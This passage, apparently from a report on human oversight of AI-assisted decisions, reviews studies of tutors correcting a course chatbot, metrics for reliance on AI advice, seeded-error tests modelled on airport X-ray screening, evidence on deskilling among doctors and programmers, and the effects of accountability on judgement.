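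Following the formula every time would have led to more mistakes about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, largely because judges would have required cash from more people who did not need that condition. A court manager who saw only that judges rejected a quarter of the recommendations might have told them to follow the formula more often, and so made their decisions worse.

This method compares ways of working across many cases. A judge cannot learn from it whether a particular person would have come back to court without paying, so it is feedback for the court more than for the judge.

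### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Reviewers may also not know whether anyone acts on their corrections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors through a three-month university statistics course in which an AI chat assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved differently. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors did not read most of them.

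One of the researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and took part in two workshops, one after six weeks and the other after twelve. For the first two months, the tutors' comments did not change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before exposing students to the results.

In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their comments had any effect. Most also found the work repetitive. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. But some found the work meaningful. One described commenting on the assistant's mistakes as "a dopamine hit", and others liked learning from the conversations.

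In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations by features such as length | Seven valued the control it gave them |
| Save for later | Let them mark a conversation to return to | They said little about it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Sent them comments on their own comments | They welcomed it, but one wanted it faster and more often |
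| Peer sharing | Let them post a conversation for the other tutors | It gave them some sense of community |
| Student messaging | Let them write to a student, who could not reply | Some used it to deal with specific problems, and one used it to correct the assistant |
| Revised prompt | Changed the assistant's instructions once, using themes from their comments | They liked having an effect but wanted continuing changes |

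The revised prompt mainly told the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

Between the workshops, ratings of mastery of the task rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. This is encouraging, but two of the three questions behind the rating asked whether the tutors got information about their performance. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect the inbox of such information that the researchers had just given them. Ratings of how stimulating the task was became more varied, which suggests that the changes helped some tutors more than others. Ratings of how connected the work made them feel to other people stayed the same or fell for seven tutors, although the tutors spoke warmly about sharing conversations.

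The doubt about impact persisted in the second workshop, where all eight tutors raised it and one said that the effect of their work was "not always so visible". Everybody's comments went into a single revision, so each tutor had little chance to see what their own comments had achieved. The tutors also had no good way to find out whether a student had gone on to understand the statistics, and none of the six changes gave them one.

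Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for a missing link between people's corrections, the system and those it affects. They also found that the tutors had no agreed standard. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Tutors cannot learn from an inbox whether their judgement was good until the teaching staff have decided how much help the assistant should give.

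Eight tutors on one course are too few to support general claims about reviewers. The study had no comparison group, and the tutors got all six changes at once and used them for only about three weeks, towards the end of a busy semester. We therefore cannot tell which change raised the ratings or whether the improvement would have lasted. The study also did not measure whether the tutors' comments were right or whether students learned more after the prompt changed. It is more useful as a detailed account of how people can still doubt that their work matters after a considerable effort to show them that it does.

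An employer could still act on this with little effort by telling reviewers each month what it changed because of their corrections, and which corrections it rejected and why. If it does not intend to use the corrections, it should probably stop asking for them.

### Scoring judgement from a log

A log can show how good people's judgement is if it records, for each case, their first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the right answer once it is known.

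Suppose a handler decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 900 of them. The handler corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors and overrides 20 of its right answers.

Final accuracy = AI's accuracy + (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) / all cases

= 90% + (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 92%

The handler overrode the AI in 60 cases, or 6%. That rate alone is a poor measure of their judgement. Accuracy would have been 96% if all 60 overrides had corrected errors, and 84% if they had all changed right answers to wrong ones. Overriding 60 cases at random would have corrected about 6 errors and introduced about 54, for an accuracy of about 85%.

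The first judgement adds a good deal more. Suppose the handler had recorded one in every case:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Right, after switching | 160 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, after keeping the first answer | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right, after keeping the first answer | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong, after switching | 20 |
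| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

The handler alone was right in 78% of cases, so the AI helped the handler a lot and the handler helped the AI a little. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, summarise such a log in two measures:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that the person changed to match right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

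= 160 / (160 + 20) = 89%

Relative self-reliance = right first judgements that the person kept against wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

= 40 / (40 + 20) = 67%

Both leave out the 760 cases in which the handler and the AI agreed from the start. In those cases, nobody can tell whether the handler relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also explains.

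Schemmer and colleagues therefore define overreliance more narrowly than usual. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the usual definition, which would include 60 of the AI's 100 errors here. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 20 cases in which the handler first had the right answer. The difference affects what help the handler needs. A handler who gave up 20 right answers may need more confidence or a second opinion. In the 40 cases that both the handler and the AI got wrong, the handler probably lacked some knowledge, and more confidence would only have made things worse.

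Researchers also use simpler measures, such as the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 180 out of 240, or 75%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula. Like the override rate, the switch fraction measures how often people follow advice, but not whether they should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) clearly distinguishes the two.

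A change in the work can raise one reliance measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Whether such a change helps depends on how many cases each measure covers. In the handler's log, a ten-point fall in self-reliance would mean 6 fewer right decisions, while a ten-point fall in AI reliance would mean 18 fewer. Self-reliance would matter more if the AI were wrong more often.

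Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Adding highlighted words as an explanation raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that people had not simply followed the AI more often. That seems a little too confident, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a real fall in self-reliance.

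The measures can also detect changes that don't show up in accuracy. Haduong and Smith used them on the same kind of task. Fining people for wrong answers barely changed accuracy, but relative self-reliance fell by about 6% among people who got no explanations and 8% among those who got AI-written explanations. Some people with money at stake seem to have given up right answers they would otherwise have kept.

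A single score for appropriate reliance doesn't show how often people correct wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people corrected about 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them. The paper rightly warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

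Scoring 100% on both measures is not a fair target either. In the handler's log, the AI was right in 180 of the 240 initial disagreements. A handler who couldn't tell when the AI was right would do best to follow it every time, which would give a relative self-reliance of zero and an accuracy of 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more reasonable benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's. Relative self-reliance also partly rewards people for sticking to lucky guesses, because many right first answers are guesses on a task as hard as spotting fake reviews.

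Keeping the log takes time, and asking for a first judgement can change how people decide, so the council could ask for first judgements in only a random tenth of cases. It would also have to find the right answers for cases with no visible outcome. Senior staff could decide some of these cases afresh, without seeing what the handler or the AI had said. The handler could then see where they had disagreed with the AI and who had been right, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure.

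### Seeded errors

The better the AI is, the longer it takes to learn whether people catch its mistakes. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases encounters about 20 errors, and the employer may not know which cases they are. The employer can find out sooner by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

A seeded test still needs a lot of cases. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The usual margin of error for a 95% interval is

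1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The reviewer's true catch rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, and a colleague who caught 70% might be no better. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 seeded errors. If one case in 50 is seeded, a reviewer has to review 2,500 cases to see just 50 seeded errors. Pooling the results of ten reviewers who each saw 50 would give a margin of only about 4 points for the whole team, so seeding can show that a process is failing long before there is enough data to rank individual reviewers fairly.

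Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether the threat was a test, and the officer then examines the real bag without the added image. The officers have no AI recommendation to accept or reject, but they face much the same problem as someone who reviews the output of a very accurate system. They have to keep looking for something they almost never find, and people tend to miss rare things more often than common ones.

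In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 officers had taken over four years at one European airport. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell officers apart. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. Reliability rose with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

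New reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times as long the new test is. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82.

On average, an officer had to see 125 seeded images in half a year for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. It took 214 images to reach 0.8, the minimum Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for someone, and 481 to reach 0.9. The number of images needed rose as the officers' scores improved, because a test that nearly everybody passes cannot separate the good from the very good. In the last half-year, 82% of the officers in this analysis had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

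They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of the tests. Officers who did better on seeded images were more likely to find it, and the fitted model predicts that one who scored one standard deviation above average on them would find roughly 85%. This is good evidence that people who catch more seeded errors also tend to catch more real ones. But officers caught a larger share of the seeded images than of the smuggled items, so an employer should not assume that someone who catches 90% of seeded errors will catch 90% of real ones.

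The airport's scores also did not count false alarms. An officer who reported a threat in every bag would have caught every seeded image. In an office, the same score would reward a reviewer for rejecting everything the AI proposed, even if the AI was right nine times in ten. The employer should also include cases in which it knows the AI is right and count how often reviewers reject them.

### Gaming, artificial error rates and trust

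When errors are planted to test people, they may learn to recognise signs of planting rather than the errors themselves. Airport officers have reported spotting some seeded threats because they looked fake. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle while a laptop, watch and belt line up with the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) asked 83 officers to search images from a real airport, including 600 with seeded threats that other officers had already rated for such flaws.

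About one seeded image in six had a visible flaw. Officers found a threat more easily if it lined up badly with other items, but not if it seemed to pass through another object. The overall effect was small, as Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without the badly aligned images, officers would have missed 12.8% of seeded threats instead of 11.7%. Flaws were much more common when the software added a threat to loose items in a tray than when it added one to a bag, so airports could avoid many of them by choosing images more carefully.

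If every seeded grant application comes from a "J. Smith" or arrives at nine on a Monday, reviewers will soon notice and tell one another. Seeds that copy errors the AI has made, with the details changed, should be harder to recognise as seeds. The mix of errors also matters, because an office could get almost any score by choosing which kind to seed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught far more of the apparent typing mistakes than of the errors that required them to know the reporting rules.

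Seeding also changes the error rate reviewers see. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000 and the office turns another 30 into seeded errors. Reviewers now see mistakes in 5% of cases instead of 2%. They will probably look harder, which is part of the purpose at airports. But if the office seeds errors only during an annual audit, the audit will measure how people behave when mistakes are unusually common, and they may catch a smaller share of mistakes during the rest of the year.

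More vigilance is not always worthwhile. If the council's system is so accurate that checking every award costs more than it saves, seeding enough errors to make handlers check them all would waste their time. Seeding makes more sense where a missed error would be very harmful, as with a bomb on an aircraft.

Seeding extra errors can also make people distrust a good system and reject more of its correct answers. The office can limit this by revealing each seeded error as soon as the reviewer has decided, whether or not they caught it, and by publishing the AI's error rate excluding seeded errors. The office must remove each seeded error before it affects an applicant.

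*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) found that people detected more of the rare targets when they were given false feedback about their misses. The researchers thought that people miss so many rare targets because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. An employer who similarly exaggerated how much reviewers miss might catch more errors for a while, but reviewers who believe they miss a lot may also reject more right answers. Once they discovered the lie, they would have good reason to doubt everything else the employer told them about their judgement.

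Honest tests can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no seeded image. Similarly, a reviewer might flag a suspicious award, learn that it was not seeded and let it through. Any flagged case that turns out not to be a test should get a proper check.

Neither airport study measured whether the tests affected officers' trust in their employer. The officers in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the monitoring, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores. An office that starts seeding errors should at least tell reviewers in advance and explain how it will use the results. Reviewers who first learn about the seeded errors from a warning letter will probably treat every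 later odd case as a trap.

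## Keeping and building skill

Seeded errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes with the AI, but not whether they are getting better or worse at the work itself. Suppose the council's handler gets 78% of cases right alone and 92% with the AI system. After a year, the system breaks down for a week and the handler gets 74% right. A colleague in another office, who also started at 78% but never had the system, now gets 82%.

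The system has clearly improved the handler's assisted decisions. But the handler has lost 4 percentage points of existing skill, and has missed another 4 that a year of ordinary practice would probably have taught them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a measure that covers both:

Skilling effect = decision quality without AI after a period of using it − decision quality at that point if the person had never used it

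= 74% − 82% = −8 percentage points

A negative figure means deskilling, and a positive one means the person has learned something that lasts without assistance. An office that compared the handler only with their earlier self would detect only half the deskilling. If the handler had scored 80% during the breakdown, the office might even have concluded that the AI had taught them something. Results can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as when people gain experience, different cases come in or resources run short.

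### The practice that automation removes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, argued that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Such skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. Operators also step in only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

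Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most reliable systems give people the least practice, and so may need the most spending on training. Operators may also miss the manual work. At one plant, they switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were there.

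Bainbridge offered arguments and examples more than measurements of how fast skill fades, and a council office differs from a chemical plant. The handler still sees every file, so they get plenty of practice if they form their own view of each one, but almost none if they only click "approve". No alarm sounds when an award is wrong, so the handler needs the skill every day to notice the system's errors, not only when the system breaks down.

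### What people learn from AI help

People often learn from advice without meaning to, as when a colleague helps with a difficult case. This is called incidental learning. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether AI help has the same effect. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, was relevant to three questions: one before the help, one with it and one afterwards. When people improved, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement they had made:

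Learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Somebody who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. Each row below is a separate experiment with between 221 and 268 people.

| AI help | Improvement during the help | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
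| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions, but only explanations without recommendations led to more learning than no help. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. People who saw only the fact about avocados had to work out which meal it favoured, a step they could skip when the AI named the meal. Answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help people learn, perhaps because they could keep or change their answer without studying the AI's reasons.

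The AI was always right and a typical session lasted about six minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about lasting skill or what people learn from an AI that makes mistakes. Participants also had only two meals to choose from, so the explanation nearly revealed the answer. A doctor considering ten possible diagnoses would have much more left to work out.

### Explaining the mistake a person would probably make

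A recommendation may still teach people something if its explanation addresses the mistake they would have made. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made.

In one example, Natalie is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. A second model, trained on choices that ordinary people made without help, predicts that most people would choose resistance training. The software then compares the two exercises on each consideration, using weights learned from an exercise expert's choices. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

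| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors and in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The software drops the considerations on which the exercises are equal, and a language model turns the rest into prose. In Natalie's case, the explanation is that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including its suitability for groups, which doesn't help somebody who had resistance training in mind.

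The researchers tested this online with 628 people, who chose among seven exercises for fictional characters. Each person made five choices alone, then 14 with one of the designs below, then another five alone. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. "Higher" and "lower" mark groups of designs whose ratings differed significantly.

| Design | Right answers afterwards, without AI | Felt competence | Felt autonomy |
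|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | Lower | Higher |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% | Higher | Lower |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | Higher | Higher |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | Higher | Higher |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 43% | Lower | Lower |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from the ordinary explanation, and they were about as accurate while using it (56% against 58%). This is good evidence that a recommendation need not prevent learning. But the advantage of 8 percentage points was less than half a question per person, and the test came immediately afterwards. The predicted contrast's advantage over a random contrast could be due to chance, so we don't yet know whether an employer needs a model of its staff's mistakes or could compare the AI's choice with any sensible alternative.

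Contrasting people's own choices with the AI's made them feel less competent and less free, though they learned about as much as people who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a predicted human choice. It is probably easier to hear why "many people" would be wrong than why you are. Across the designs with AI, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so an employer can't find out by asking staff whether a system builds their skill.

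The new skill did not protect people from the AI's errors either. They followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time, whether they were given the predicted contrast or the ordinary explanation. The test was hard because the researchers had the AI give wrong answers that people would probably have chosen anyway. The method also depends on having facts to teach. Exercise has plenty, but Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, where a recruiter may seldom find out why one applicant would have done better than another.

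### Choosing the type of help

Different people may need different help at different times. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to choose between no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. Reinforcement learning finds which actions lead to the highest reward, in this case from records of 142 people doing an earlier version of the exercise task. The reward was

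Reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI

The software optimizes only for today's decisions when λ is 0, and only for what people can do alone later when λ is 1. It took account of how much each person enjoyed effortful thinking, how well they had done so far, and whether the AI was right.

In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, software trained for accuracy led to better AI-assisted decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people who enjoyed thinking were 75% accurate with the software, compared with 59% alone and 71% for the AI alone. But the software had information about when the AI was wrong and could withhold its advice, which no employer's software could do reliably.

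Training the software to help people learn worked less well. It beat the accuracy-trained version only in the first experiment, among people who got less enjoyment from thinking, and even then it did no better than always giving a recommendation and explanation. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of any type of help that reliably teaches people, which left the software without a very effective option to choose.

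A simpler approach is to tell people that a decision matters without telling them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tried this with about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games an AI showed players the best move at critical moments, and in others it only told them that the moment was critical. Being shown the move helped more at the time, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. The alert alone helped with both the critical move and later ones. For expert players, it gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, but weaker players benefited less from it.

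The players may have made the later mistakes because they were in a position they had not planned for, rather than because they had lost any skill. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A handler who takes over a case that the AI has managed for weeks would need time to catch up, however skilled they are.

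*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more AI help with logic puzzles when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once the help was removed. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked. People who struggle may both ask more and reason less, so asking may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that limiting AI requests may achieve little if employers don't also change how people use the help.

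### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Much of the concern about experienced professionals losing skill comes from one medical study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

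The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

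*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI. The AI may not have fully made up for the skill doctors had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months also seems a very short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. If so, the remedy might be to restore their attention rather than retrain them.

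A Norwegian trial found no lasting change in how often doctors detected a growth of at least 5 mm in a patient. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
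|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped less experienced doctors find growths while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards stayed somewhat above its original level, mainly because the doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did few of the later examinations. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the increase almost disappeared, so it is weak evidence of learning. Experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly at any point.

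This is evidence against a large, permanent loss of skill, but it does not directly contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital planning for an outage of several months, but it would not rule out worse performance just after the AI fails.

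The trial could also have missed some deskilling. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies well over a year after their first, and might have improved more without AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. A retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, provides some evidence against deskilling, since doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. But it covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

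### Cancer specialists and programmers

Staff may notice a loss of skill before it appears in performance figures. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan and colleagues followed cancer specialists in radiation oncology for a year as they used AI. Early gains in efficiency hid what they call "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement. The study is useful evidence of how people might lose skill without noticing at first, but specialists' accounts of their own judgement cannot establish how much worse their unaided decisions became. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people judge their own learning badly, which is another reason for caution.

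In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a skills quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and that difference could have been due to chance. Developers who asked the AI to explain ideas tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so their approach may not be the reason.

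These developers learned less about the new library but, unlike the Polish doctors, had no existing skill in it to lose. Their case is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. How much this matters depends on whether they will ever have to work on such code without AI or judge whether the AI's code is right.

### Ways to keep people in practice

An office could have its handlers decide some cases without the AI. If the council's handler did this for 50 of every 1,000 cases, at 78% accuracy instead of 92%, they would make 7 more mistakes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which keeping a less accurate person involved makes results worse now but builds skill for later.

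If this practice prevented the whole 8-point loss of skill, it would avoid 80 mistakes per 1,000 cases handled during a breakdown. The system would have to be down for nearly 9% of cases before the benefits of practice outweighed its drawbacks, so breakdowns alone are a weak reason for it. But if practice also helped the handler catch 40 of the system's 100 errors instead of 30, it would avoid about 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases even without breakdowns. These figures are invented, but an employer should probably worry more about everyday checking than about emergencies.

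The office could avoid most of the extra mistakes by showing the AI's answer after the handler decides but before payment. It could then also use the decision log to check whether the handler's unaided judgement was getting worse. But people may try less hard when they know they will get help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

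Rotation gives people whole days or weeks to get used to working without AI. The Polish doctors already had something similar, since they performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. An employer that tries rotation should therefore measure whether it keeps people skilled.

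Simulation lets people practise without harming anybody. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. For the council, old files with known answers would be enough. Handlers could work through ten a month, including some that the AI got wrong, and see their results immediately. No simulator can prepare people for a fault that nobody has thought of, so they also need practice at investigating unfamiliar problems.

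Designers could also reduce the AI's help as people improve. A new handler might begin with contrastive explanations, move on to alerts without recommendations, and later decide routine cases alone. The chess experiment partly supports this, because experts did well with less help. In Norway, experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so withdrawing it from them would apparently have done little harm. But nobody has shown that a gradual reduction builds more skill than working without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent the losses ordinary assistants cause, but that they had not yet produced gains beyond what people achieve without AI. If the AI remains more accurate than the expert, reducing its help also makes current decisions worse.

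### Which skills are worth keeping?

If the AI is more accurate than the person using it, there is a good case for letting some skills lapse. A doctor could spend time with patients instead of practising a task that a machine does better, and each unaided decision is more likely to be wrong. Many systems can also stop when they fail. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where that is easy and cheap, and most hardship grants, for example, can wait a day. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points out that evidence from earlier technologies mostly goes against the idea that such tools make people less capable.

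Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt that preserving a skill makes people good supervisors when their skill is inferior to the computer's. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a person cannot reliably check the computer with that same judgement.

One reason to keep skills is to catch the AI's mistakes. A system's average accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are wrong, and a physician who can no longer read a scan may not notice a wrong one. Skilled people are also needed to judge whether next year's system is better than this year's, because that comparison requires correct answers that come from neither system. They also need to be able to take over immediately when a system fails. If the AI stops halfway through a colonoscopy, the doctor has to finish the examination without it.

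Both arguments are right, but about different skills. Everyone who approves decisions needs to be able to recognise a missing document, find out from an applicant what they left off the form, and tell when a case is unlike those the system usually gets right. They do not need to stay fast at adding up income by hand. A smaller group could keep the ability to decide difficult cases from scratch. They would practise often, provide the right answers for audits, and take over when the system fails. But the council would still need a way to train new members of that group, because its present experts learned on routine cases, which it is most likely to give to the AI.

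## What being held accountable does to judgement

A handler who can still recognise a bad award also needs a reason to look for one when busy. Employers often try to supply that reason by telling people they will have to answer for their decisions. In the checking model, this raises L, the loss the handler bears if an error stands, so more checks become worth making. But the handler now wants to avoid an awkward conversation with a manager, and can do so either by getting the decision right or by picking whichever decision the manager will find hardest to criticise.

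Hall (2015) notes that accountability can reduce cognitive biases or make them worse, and links it to problems such as flawed performance evaluations. The effect depends largely on whom people expect to answer to and when they find out.

### Three ways to prepare an explanation

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some of these participants knew that the other person was consistently liberal or conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's politics. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position.

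Trained scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone who recognised two competing considerations, such as punishing terrible crimes and not executing innocent people, scored 3, and someone who also worked out how the two relate scored 5.

| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
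|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Somebody with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and could not tell what their audience wanted to hear. They seem to have prepared by imagining objections. People who knew the audience's politics could prepare with less effort by shifting their opinions towards the audience's. When they wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, they gave more liberal opinions to a liberal and more conservative opinions to a conservative than anonymous participants did. Once people had committed to a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they mostly looked for reasons why they had been right.

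The gain from an unknown audience was only half a point on a seven-point scale. It was also a gain in the complexity of people's thinking, which is not the same as accuracy, and accuracy can't be checked on a question like the death penalty. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information of little value. A handler who expects questions might read the whole file and give weight to an irrelevant detail.

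All three reactions could occur in the council office. If managers praise the new system and circulate a monthly list of who departs from it most, handlers know what their managers think, and the easy way to prepare for their questions is to agree with the system. *Do the Right Thing* describes something similar in a simulated meeting with advertising professionals, where accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. If a manager asks for reasons only after a complaint, the handler has already approved the award and will probably defend it.

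Commitment also complicates the advice to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. A handler who has recorded a first judgement and expects to justify it may defend it against a better answer from the AI. Defending it would help when the handler was right, as many of the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial were before they deferred to a failing system. With an accurate system, it would do more harm than good. An office could reduce the pressure to defend first judgements by treating them as private notes and asking handlers to explain only their final decisions.

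### When accountability makes people think harder

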